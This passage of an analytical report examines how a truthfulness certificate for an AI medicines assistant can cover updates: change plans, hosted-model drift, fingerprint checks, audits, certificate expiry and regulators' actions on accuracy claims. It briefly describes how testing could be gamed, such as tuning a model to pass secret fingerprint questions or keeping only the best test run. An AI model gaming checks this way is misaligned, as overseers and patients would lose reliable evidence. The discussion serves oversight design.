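The best repair is to test each release instead of each change. The operator submits the exact configuration it wants to deploy, which must pass the strictest test that applies to any of its changes, along with the targeted questions for all of them. The certifier then tests only the few combinations the operator wants to release. If a combined release fails, the operator may not know which change was responsible and will have to test them separately.

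Changes made one after another can also add up. Usama and Qadir applied four updates in sequence to two models and measured the share of answers that changed outside all four declared subjects. Without anchoring, the share was 19.0% in one model and 41.1% in the other. With anchoring, it was 4.3% and 5.8%. Many of these changes may have been harmless, but the medicines plan still compares every fine-tune with the certified version so that small losses can't accumulate unnoticed.

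### A better average and a worse drug class

Suppose an update reduces total false answers from 100 to 90, but errors about blood thinners rise from 3 to 9. If the sample contains 75 questions about blood thinners, the error rate for these drugs rises from 4% to 12%. The update passes the standard marks, although it makes the system less reliable on drugs that can cause fatal bleeding.

A separate pass mark for every class of drug would require far too many questions to be a practical remedy. With twenty classes and a three-point margin for each, the certifier would need about 700 questions per class, or 14,000 in all, for a sound update to have an 80% chance of passing every mark. If it sets separate marks only for the four classes in which mistakes do most harm, it needs about 480 per class, or 1,900 in all. There is a precedent in Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring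 disease, which its maker updated under an FDA plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes how the new version had to meet the original device's marks for sensitivity and specificity and, for subgroups of patients, be no worse than the previous version within set margins.

For the other sixteen classes, the pharmacists sort the newly wrong answers by drug and ask further questions wherever errors cluster. This safeguard is weaker because a few extra errors may not look like a cluster.

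The operator could also keep the old version for questions about blood thinners and use the new one for everything else, but software would have to recognise which questions are about blood thinners. When Usama and Qadir used a language model to send only questions on an update's subject to the new version, the model recognised 63–77% of those questions, and the update lost 10–25% of its intended effect. Recognising drug names is probably easier, but a user who asks about "my heart tablets" might still get the wrong version.

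### An envelope that permits almost anything

A developer might propose this clause: "The operator may retrain or reconfigure the assistant in any way that maintains its quality." Every update would comply with such a plan. Usama and Qadir make this point formally. If the declared region covers every possible question, no change can fall outside it, so the declaration is uninformative.

The width of the envelope matters because the developer wants the plan in order to avoid full re-evaluations. If each new version had to pass one, the width wouldn't matter. A smaller test is justified only if the limits on the change rule out effects that the test doesn't measure. A test of a few hundred questions is therefore enough if the plan says "Replace leaflets with their current official versions", but not if it says "Improve the assistant's medical knowledge".

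Developers also have an honest reason to declare too much, since they can't tell where an update will have an effect. In Usama and Qadir's experiments, a description of an update's subject poorly predicted which other answers would change. A short trial run of the training predicted them much better. Even with the trial run, the developer had to declare 19–40% of all questions to keep the changes elsewhere down to 5%.

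The certifier can narrow the envelope by setting three conditions for each class of change:

- The operator states what will stay the same.
- It describes, before the update exists, a test result that would block the release.
- The certifier publishes the share of users' questions that the declared change covers.

If the operator can't meet the first two conditions, the change needs a full re-evaluation. The published share lets users see when a declaration is broad, but someone still has to decide how broad it can be. Delegates at the British workshop had a similar problem with devices intended for "all patients". They disagreed about whether use in a new population would then count as a change, but agreed that extending a device from adults to children probably would.

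### Truthfulness in general

The operator of a general chatbot might want a certificate stating simply that the chatbot is truthful. A random sample of 2,000 questions from all its users would be large enough, because it would bound the average error rate across their questions as well as 2,000 questions do for medicines.

But the average would mean very little. If a subject makes up 0.1% of conversations, the sample would include about two questions on it, and a user interested in that subject would learn almost nothing from the certificate. The mix of subjects would also change with the news and as people found new uses for the chatbot, so a rate measured in spring might not hold in autumn. Pharmacists can check answers about drugs against official product information, but no equivalent reference covers history, cooking, law and personal advice together, and many answers would be neither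 true nor false.

Updates make the problem worse because the operator can't choose a targeted test when an update could affect any subject, and can't easily tell which differences the update caused. When Usama and Qadir processed the same open-ended prompts in different batches without changing the model, the substance of 11–21% of the responses changed. None of the updates they tested met their standard for open-ended chat, even with anchoring.

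The FDA acknowledges a related difficulty in its discussion paper, as quoted in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, a report by RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists. The agency thinks generative AI devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs for the usual testing of a representative sample, and it is considering competence tests like those doctors take. A chatbot could be certified this way, but the certificate would show that it had passed certain exams, not how often it says false things to its users.

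The general claim cannot be repaired. The operator can obtain separate certificates for medicines, tax or building regulations, each with its own questions, experts and change plan, and tell users that everything else is uncertified. The medicines plan works because its domain is narrow enough for the certifier to draw a meaningful sample and for pharmacists to agree on what is true.

### How much grading the plan saves

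This estimate counts the answers that pharmacists judge in a year, compared with repeating the original evaluation of 2,000 questions after every update.

| Work in a year | With the plan | Full re-evaluation each time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 document refreshes | 7,200 | 24,000 |
| 3 prompt edits | 2,700 | 6,000 |
| 1 reduction in precision | 900 | 2,000 |
| 2 fine-tunes | 7,800 | 4,000 |
| 1 full re-evaluation | 2,000 | Not needed |
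| **Total** | **20,600** | **36,000** |

The plan saves 15,400 judgements, or 43%. At five minutes each, that is nearly 1,300 hours of pharmacists' time. The estimate assumes that:

- each refresh changes about 100 safety statements
- 15% of answers make different claims after a prompt edit or a change of precision, and 30% after a fine-tune
- every update passes at the first attempt, apart from a few safety questions in each refresh, which add too little work to matter
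- the operator keeps the same base model all year

The 15% may be too low, given how much responses varied between batches in Usama and Qadir's chat test, although answers based on leaflets should vary less. At 30%, the total would rise to 24,200. Separate pass marks for four dangerous drug classes would add about 5,000 judgements for the two fine-tunes.

All of the net saving in judgements comes from the small, frequent changes. A fine-tune takes almost twice as many judgements under the plan, because the pharmacists grade more questions and also judge many of the old version's answers. An operator that made only two fine-tunes a year would need 9,800 judgements with the plan and 4,000 without it. The extra work would provide a more informative test, since the original evaluation can't show whether an update has made the assistant worse if it stays within the 5% limit.

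An automated judge could reduce the grading further, but *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that the FDA's guidance on change plans sets no thresholds for validating language models as judges. The paper proposes that if a judge helped select an update, the maker should also document an independent clinical evaluation. In the medicines plan, pharmacists decide whether an update passes.

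### Comparison with published templates

No published template for language-model systems appears to combine classes of change with numerical pass marks. Ketryx, a software vendor, offers an *FDA Predetermined Change Control Plan (PCCP) Template* in which device makers replace the details of a hypothetical device with their own. IMDRF's document calls for pass marks that are quantitative, statistically sound and clinically meaningful, but deliberately doesn't define which types of change are acceptable. *Statement 23*, a standard from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, tells government agencies to validate their models and lists factual correctness as a possible measure, but doesn't set a pass mark for it.

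Two academic frameworks include parts of the medicines plan. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* distinguishes between routine maintenance, adjustment, retraining and changes of intended use, and includes a file recording the reason and evidence for each modification. *Total product lifecycle regulatory considerations and recommendations for generative AI-enabled medical devices* recommends minimum scores for subgroups, and a rollback under the change plan if the system's outputs become too unstable.

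The idea has also spread beyond medical devices. In toxicology, any change to a test method that regulators have adopted typically means years of revalidation, so an AI model that takes in new reference data could lose its official acceptance. *Next generation validation for next generation risk assessment* proposes using change plans to solve this, with regulators certifying the method's whole lifecycle instead of one fixed version. A truthfulness certificate with a change plan would cover the medicines assistant in much the same way.

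The pass marks are the hardest part to borrow. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) criticises the FDA's discussion paper for not explaining how makers should work out the requirements that determine the pass marks. The same criticism applies to the 5% limit and the one-point margin here. They produce a workable test, but the statistics don't show that one false answer in twenty is acceptable to people taking medicines.

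## Which version a certificate covers, who checks it and when it lapses

A change plan protects users only while the system answering them is the one the certifier tested, or a later version that passed its own test. The operator may not know whether this is still true. Many operators rent a language model that runs on the supplier's servers, and their software requests it by name. The supplier can change the model, or the software around it, without changing the name.

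### Hosted models that change behind a stable name

Suppliers intend some model names to move to newer versions. According to tairc's essay on AI evaluation, *Version Drift*, Google points its "latest" names at each new release of Gemini, while OpenAI and Anthropic also offer pinned names, which refer to one dated version. An operator using a moving name could receive a new base model without doing anything, and under the medicines plan a new base model ends the certificate.

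Pinning the model prevents that, but the operator can still change the prompt or the documents, and the supplier can still change its safety filters, serving software or hardware. Pinning doesn't make answers repeatable either. As tairc notes, Anthropic warns that identical requests can produce different answers even at the setting meant to remove randomness.

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, examined how much the set-up behind a pinned model name varies. OpenAI attaches a code to some responses to identify the set-up that produced them. For two months in spring 2026, the researchers sent one fixed prompt to six model names, using the same settings and account, and collected 11,600 codes for each name. A name that always led to the same set-up should have returned the same code every time.

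| Model name | Different codes | Share of responses with the commonest code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, moving name | 223 | 7.2% |
| GPT-4.1, version of April 2025 | 163 | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o, moving name | 137 | 10.4% |
| GPT-4o, version of May 2024 | 37 | 18.8% |
| GPT-4o, version of August 2024 | 129 | 10.2% |
| GPT-4o, version of November 2024 | 77 | 14.8% |

A certifier therefore can't use the code as a version number. But the study compared the codes and not the models' answers, so it doesn't show that the pinned models became more or less truthful. OpenAI hasn't published exactly what the code covers, and a new one might mean only that a different machine handled the request. OpenAI has also deprecated the code and left it out of its newer interface, so operators are losing this limited signal.

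### Tying a claim to an identifiable system

Ristea and Mavroudis point out that a safety claim about a hosted system contains two claims: that some configuration passed a test, and that people who use the system's name today reach that configuration. A certificate can be right about the test result but useless because the name now leads to a different configuration.

They call the link between a name and a configuration a resolution, *r*. A name *i* is stable in a context *C* (a period, a country, a group of users) if it leads to the same configuration *s* every time anyone uses it there:

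r(i; c) = s for every use c in C

A claim is "bound" if this holds wherever people are supposed to rely on the claim, and "unbound" otherwise. The context matters because a supplier may try out a new model on a tenth of users, and the certifier's test account could then keep reaching the old version while some of the public reached the new one.

By this definition, a name is unstable only if it leads to materially different configurations. The experiment with OpenAI's codes didn't test whether the differences were material, so its data don't fully support the paper's conclusion that none of the six names is stable enough.

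A certificate with a change plan needs a looser condition, since the assistant is supposed to change. The assistant's name should always lead to a configuration in a permitted set, which starts with the certified version and grows as updates pass their tests. The certifier could keep a public register of this set, recording for each entry the date and a hash, a short code calculated from the files that changes if anyone alters them. The operator can easily hash its own prompt, leaflets and settings. The rented model is harder to hash because only the supplier has its files.

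Ristea and Mavroudis propose two ways to identify such a model. One is cryptographic attestation, in which the supplier runs the model inside a protected part of the processor. The hardware measures the model and software when they load, and the system signs each answer with a key tied to that measurement. A certifier can then check which configuration produced an answer without seeing the model. Any change, even a harmless one, produces a different measurement, so the certifier would have to add each harmless change to the register.

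Attestation would catch a supplier that hid an update, but it depends on the supplier's cooperation and on an honest initial set-up. It doesn't work if the supplier controls the whole attestation system. It would also be expensive, and the infrastructure for managing its keys at commercial scale doesn't exist yet.

Behavioural fingerprinting needs no cooperation from the supplier. The certifier records the certified system's answers to a fixed set of questions and later checks whether the running system answers in the same way. A match shows only that the system is probably the same. Existing methods are good at telling one model from another, and one distinguished 42 versions with over 95% accuracy using eight questions. But they weren't designed to detect small changes within one model, or to ignore the ordinary variation in a supplier's servers. A supplier that recognised the questions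 could also tune a new model to answer them as the old one did. To make this harder, Ristea and Mavroudis suggest keeping some questions secret, replacing them regularly and disguising them as normal traffic.

The simplest option for the medicines assistant may be for its operator to run an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) on its own machines instead of renting one. The operator could then hash the weights and keep them as long as it likes. It would have to pay for the machines, and the best available model might not be open.

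### A supplier that replaces the model without notice

Suppose the operator rents its model under a contract that requires notice of any change, but the supplier replaces the model without notice and keeps the same name. The contract may entitle the operator to compensation, but it gives the operator no way to detect the change.

The operator runs a fingerprint check every Monday. They ask the assistant the same 300 questions, with the same prompt and a frozen copy of the documents, and count the answers whose claims differ from those in the stored answers. If 5% differ even when nothing has changed, the average count is 15, and an alarm set at 27 would go off by chance less than once in five years.

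If the new model gives different claims in 15% of answers, about 45 of the 300 answers will differ and the next check will almost certainly detect the change. If only 6% differ, the change will probably go unnoticed for months. An update that alters one more answer in a hundred can raise the false-answer rate by at most about one percentage point, but that would be enough to take the assistant from 4% to its limit of 5%.

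The alarm shows only that the answers have changed, and they may not be worse. The certifier should still suspend the certificate, because nobody has tested the new model. The suspension should date from the last check that found no change, since the operator can't tell when during the week the switch happened. If the assistant gives 10,000 answers a week and the new model has raised the false-answer rate from 4% to 8%, up to 400 extra false answers will have reached users under a certificate that no longer applied.

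If the supplier still offers the old version, the operator can switch back, repeat the fingerprint check and have the certificate restored. Otherwise the assistant needs a full re-evaluation. In both cases the certifier should publish the dates when the certificate was not in force. Without this record, harm can be hard to investigate. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, when reports emerged in December 2025 that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors, it remained unclear which version had produced them and which later replaced it.

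### Who should test the updates

The developer can test its own updates, the certifier can test them on hidden questions, or an auditor can check the developer's records. The estimates assume a pharmacist needs five minutes to judge an answer.

| | Developer's own test | Certifier's hidden questions | Audit of the developer's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | About 210 hours to grade 2,500 answers | The same grading, plus collecting new questions | About 17 hours to regrade 200 answers, on top of the developer's test |
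| Independence | None | High, unless the certifier needs the developer's repeat business | Moderate, because the developer produced the evidence |
| Easiest way to cheat | Choose easy questions, grade leniently or repeat a failed test | Recognise the test and answer it with a better configuration | Leave failed tests out of the records |

An audit is good at exposing lenient grading. Suppose a developer reports 80 false answers in 2,000, but 40 of the answers it marked true are also false. An auditor who regrades a random 200 of the answers marked true can expect to find about four of the 40, and has less than a 2% chance of finding none. The audit can't show that the developer ran the test three times and kept the best result, unless the developer had to register each test before starting it.

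Hidden questions prevent the developer from preparing for the test, but each can be used only once, because it then appears in the operator's logs. The certifier should ask them through ordinary user accounts so that, like fingerprint questions, they look like normal traffic. It could also grade past conversations chosen at random from the logs. Nobody would know in advance which answers would be graded, but the users would have to consent and the operator could still tamper with the logs.

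Matching the method to the risk makes sense. The operator could test the monthly document refreshes itself, with an audit of a random few, because the certifier can see which leaflets changed. Fine-tuning can change any answer and gives the developer more to gain from a lenient test, so the certifier should test the fine-tuned model on hidden questions.

### How existing schemes handle changes

HITRUST, which certifies organisations' information security, requires an organisation to document, test and approve each change to an AI model under the organisation's own change policy before deployment. Such changes include moving to a new version or a completely different model. If another company developed the model, the organisation must also obtain and read the release notes. Assessors can check this by looking at the records of a sample of changes.

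This requirement establishes that somebody tested the new model, but sets no standard the model has to meet. An organisation could comply and still release a less truthful version if its own policy allowed that. The rule on release notes also helps little with unannounced updates, which have no release notes.

Bena, Anisetti and colleagues propose a more formal scheme in *A Certification Scheme for Large Language Models-Based Applications* (2026). A certification authority writes a certification model, which sets out the property to certify, the acceptable behaviours and the steps for collecting evidence about them. An accredited laboratory carries out the steps, and the authority signs the certificate. The evidence can cover the original training, later adaptation, and the system's use and output. If a supplier keeps its training secret, the laboratory leaves that part out or relies on documents.

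The paper defines a certificate as the certification model and the behaviours that the laboratory verified. The definition doesn't include an expiry date or a list of permitted changes. But the scheme records which pieces of evidence depend on which others, so a certifier could use this record to work out what to repeat after an update.

The paper's experiments also show that results can depend heavily on the underlying language model. Bena and colleagues certified an application that recommends security checks for cloud systems, and measured how many of its recommendations changed when they listed the same options in a different order. On average, 52% changed with one model and 76% with another. If the authority had set a maximum of 60%, the application would have lost its certificate by switching from the first model to the second.

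AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, comes closest to regular testing of truthfulness. Its owner, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), reproduced the text in its July 2026 *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body. The text requires expert third parties to test for hallucinations at least every three months but sets no maximum hallucination rate.

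AIUC-1 also requires the company to decide which changes need formal approval. Its examples are the choice of model, material changes to the system prompt, new or removed guardrails, changes to the user's workflow, and other changes with a material effect, such as a 10% rise or fall in test performance. A 10% threshold would be far too loose for the medicines assistant. If its accuracy fell by a tenth, from 96% to about 86%, its false-answer rate would more than triple.

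Three months is also a long time between tests. A supplier's update the day after a test could go unexamined until the next test, unless the operator noticed it and treated it as a change. Testing every three months is still a useful minimum for a system that seems not to have changed.

AIUC-1 certification is less independent than the phrase "third parties" suggests. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests and issues the certificates, while accredited auditors examine the other evidence. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), an article by the first firm authorised to do these audits, says AIUC also helps companies fix gaps before it tests them. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, says in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC sells insurance for certified agents, and that companies choose their own auditor and which agent to certify. He compares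 this to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them.

AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on the insurance if certified agents caused harm. This gives them a reason to test carefully, but only for harms that lead to insurance claims. A false answer about a medicine might never lead to a claim, because the user may not discover the error. AIUC discloses its commercial interest and says that certificates should inform an institution's own judgement, not replace it.

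### How long a certificate should last

Under the EU AI Act, independent assessors called notified bodies examine some high-risk systems. Article 44 limits their certificates to five years for AI in products covered by Annex I and four years for the uses in Annex III. The body can extend a certificate after a reassessment, each time by up to the same limit.

If the notified body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the provider corrects the problem by a deadline the body sets. The body must respond proportionately and give reasons, and the provider can appeal.

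Under Annex VII of the Act, the provider of a certified system must tell the notified body about any intended change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose, and about any such change it otherwise learns of. This would include a supplier's update that the provider discovered on its own. The body then decides whether the change needs a new conformity assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. Supplements are a good model for truthfulness certificates, because an update that passed its test could be added to the original certificate and would expire with it.

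Four or five years would be too long for a truthfulness certificate. In the earlier example of a frozen medicines assistant, changing facts alone took the false-answer rate past 5% during the fourth month. Other schemes use shorter periods. *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page by the software vendor Fin, says the AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months and stays valid only with the quarterly tests. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* call for independent audits at least once a year and after significant changes.

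A one-year limit would suit the medicines certificate, since the change plan already includes a full re-evaluation every year. Brecker and colleagues advised against fixed periods set without regard to the system, but a one-year limit avoids their objection if the certifier can also end the certificate early. The certifier, not the operator, should have that power. NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), from India's accreditation board for certification bodies, likewise has the certification body keep the authority to suspend and restore AI management certificates, under a legally enforceable agreement with its client.

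### Which signals should suspend a certificate

Article 72 of the AI Act, whose duties don't apply yet, requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release. The provider must follow a written plan, collect data on performance throughout the system's life, and use them to check that the system still complies. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. This analysis could reveal problems like the recalibrated risk scores in Schnurr's hospital example.

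The Act leaves the choice of warning signs largely to the provider. For a truthfulness certificate, the certifier should set them in advance, so the operator can't argue afterwards that a bad month was an exception.

| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| The running configuration isn't in the register | Suspend at once |
| The weekly fingerprint check raises an alarm | Repeat it the same day; suspend if the alarm recurs |
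| The operator misses a document refresh | Suspend until it loads and tests the current leaflets |
| A false answer could cause serious harm | Link to the leaflet for that drug; suspend if the fault affects many drugs |
| The mix of questions shifts | Recalculate the false-answer rate for the new mix; suspend if it is above 5% |
| A new whole-domain test shows that the rate is above 5% | Suspend until a corrected version passes |

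If the error rate for each type of question stays at its original level, the assistant's overall error rate rises above 5% once more than half of the questions are about contraindications. The operator can track that share without grading any answers.

Users' complaints help find particular errors, but they can't measure the false-answer rate. People report only the mistakes they notice, and a confident false statement about an unfamiliar drug is hard to notice. Complaints may also rise just because more people are using the assistant.

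The whole-domain test needs separate cutoffs for keeping and suspending the certificate. With 2,500 questions, the certifier can be 95% confident that the rate of false answers is below 5% if it finds at most 108, and 95% confident that the rate is above 5% if it finds at least 145. An assistant with a true rate of 4% would give more than 108 false answers about one time in five, so suspending its certificate for that alone would often be unfair. Between the two cutoffs, the certifier should list the certificate as "under review" and grade more answers by a fixed deadline. If the certifier still can't show that the rate is below 5%, the certificate should lapse.

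Suspension ends the operator's right to advertise the certificate, but it doesn't take the assistant out of use. This is much milder than what happens to a medical device that departs from its FDA plan, which generally becomes illegal to sell. Suspension therefore protects users only if they can see the certificate's current status, so the operator's website should link to the certifier's register instead of displaying a fixed badge.

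### When regulators challenge an accuracy claim

Consumer-protection law already gives US authorities some power over false claims about accuracy. In September 2024, the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' records for hospital staff. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The attorney general alleged that its figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals.

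Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. It agreed that if it used such figures in its marketing, it would either explain what they meant and how it had calculated them, or hire an independent auditor and keep its claims consistent with the auditor's findings. It also agreed to tell customers about known harmful uses of its products. No court ruled on the claim, so the settlement doesn't establish the true hallucination rate.

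The advertised figure would have been very hard to prove. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 100,000 summaries contains a severe hallucination, experts would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations. The result would also depend on what counted as "severe", so the duty to define the measure matters as much as the number.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a similar case in 2025 against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found 53% accuracy on general text, and the company had trained the model to classify only academic writing effectively. A figure measured on academic papers might have been sound, but it was weak evidence of how well the tool worked on the blog posts and other texts that customers wanted to check.

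The FTC's final order bars Workado from making claims about the tool's effectiveness unless it has reliable evidence at the time. By the same standard, the operator of the medicines assistant would take a legal risk if it kept advertising a 5% limit after its supplier had replaced the tested model, even if the certificate still had months left.
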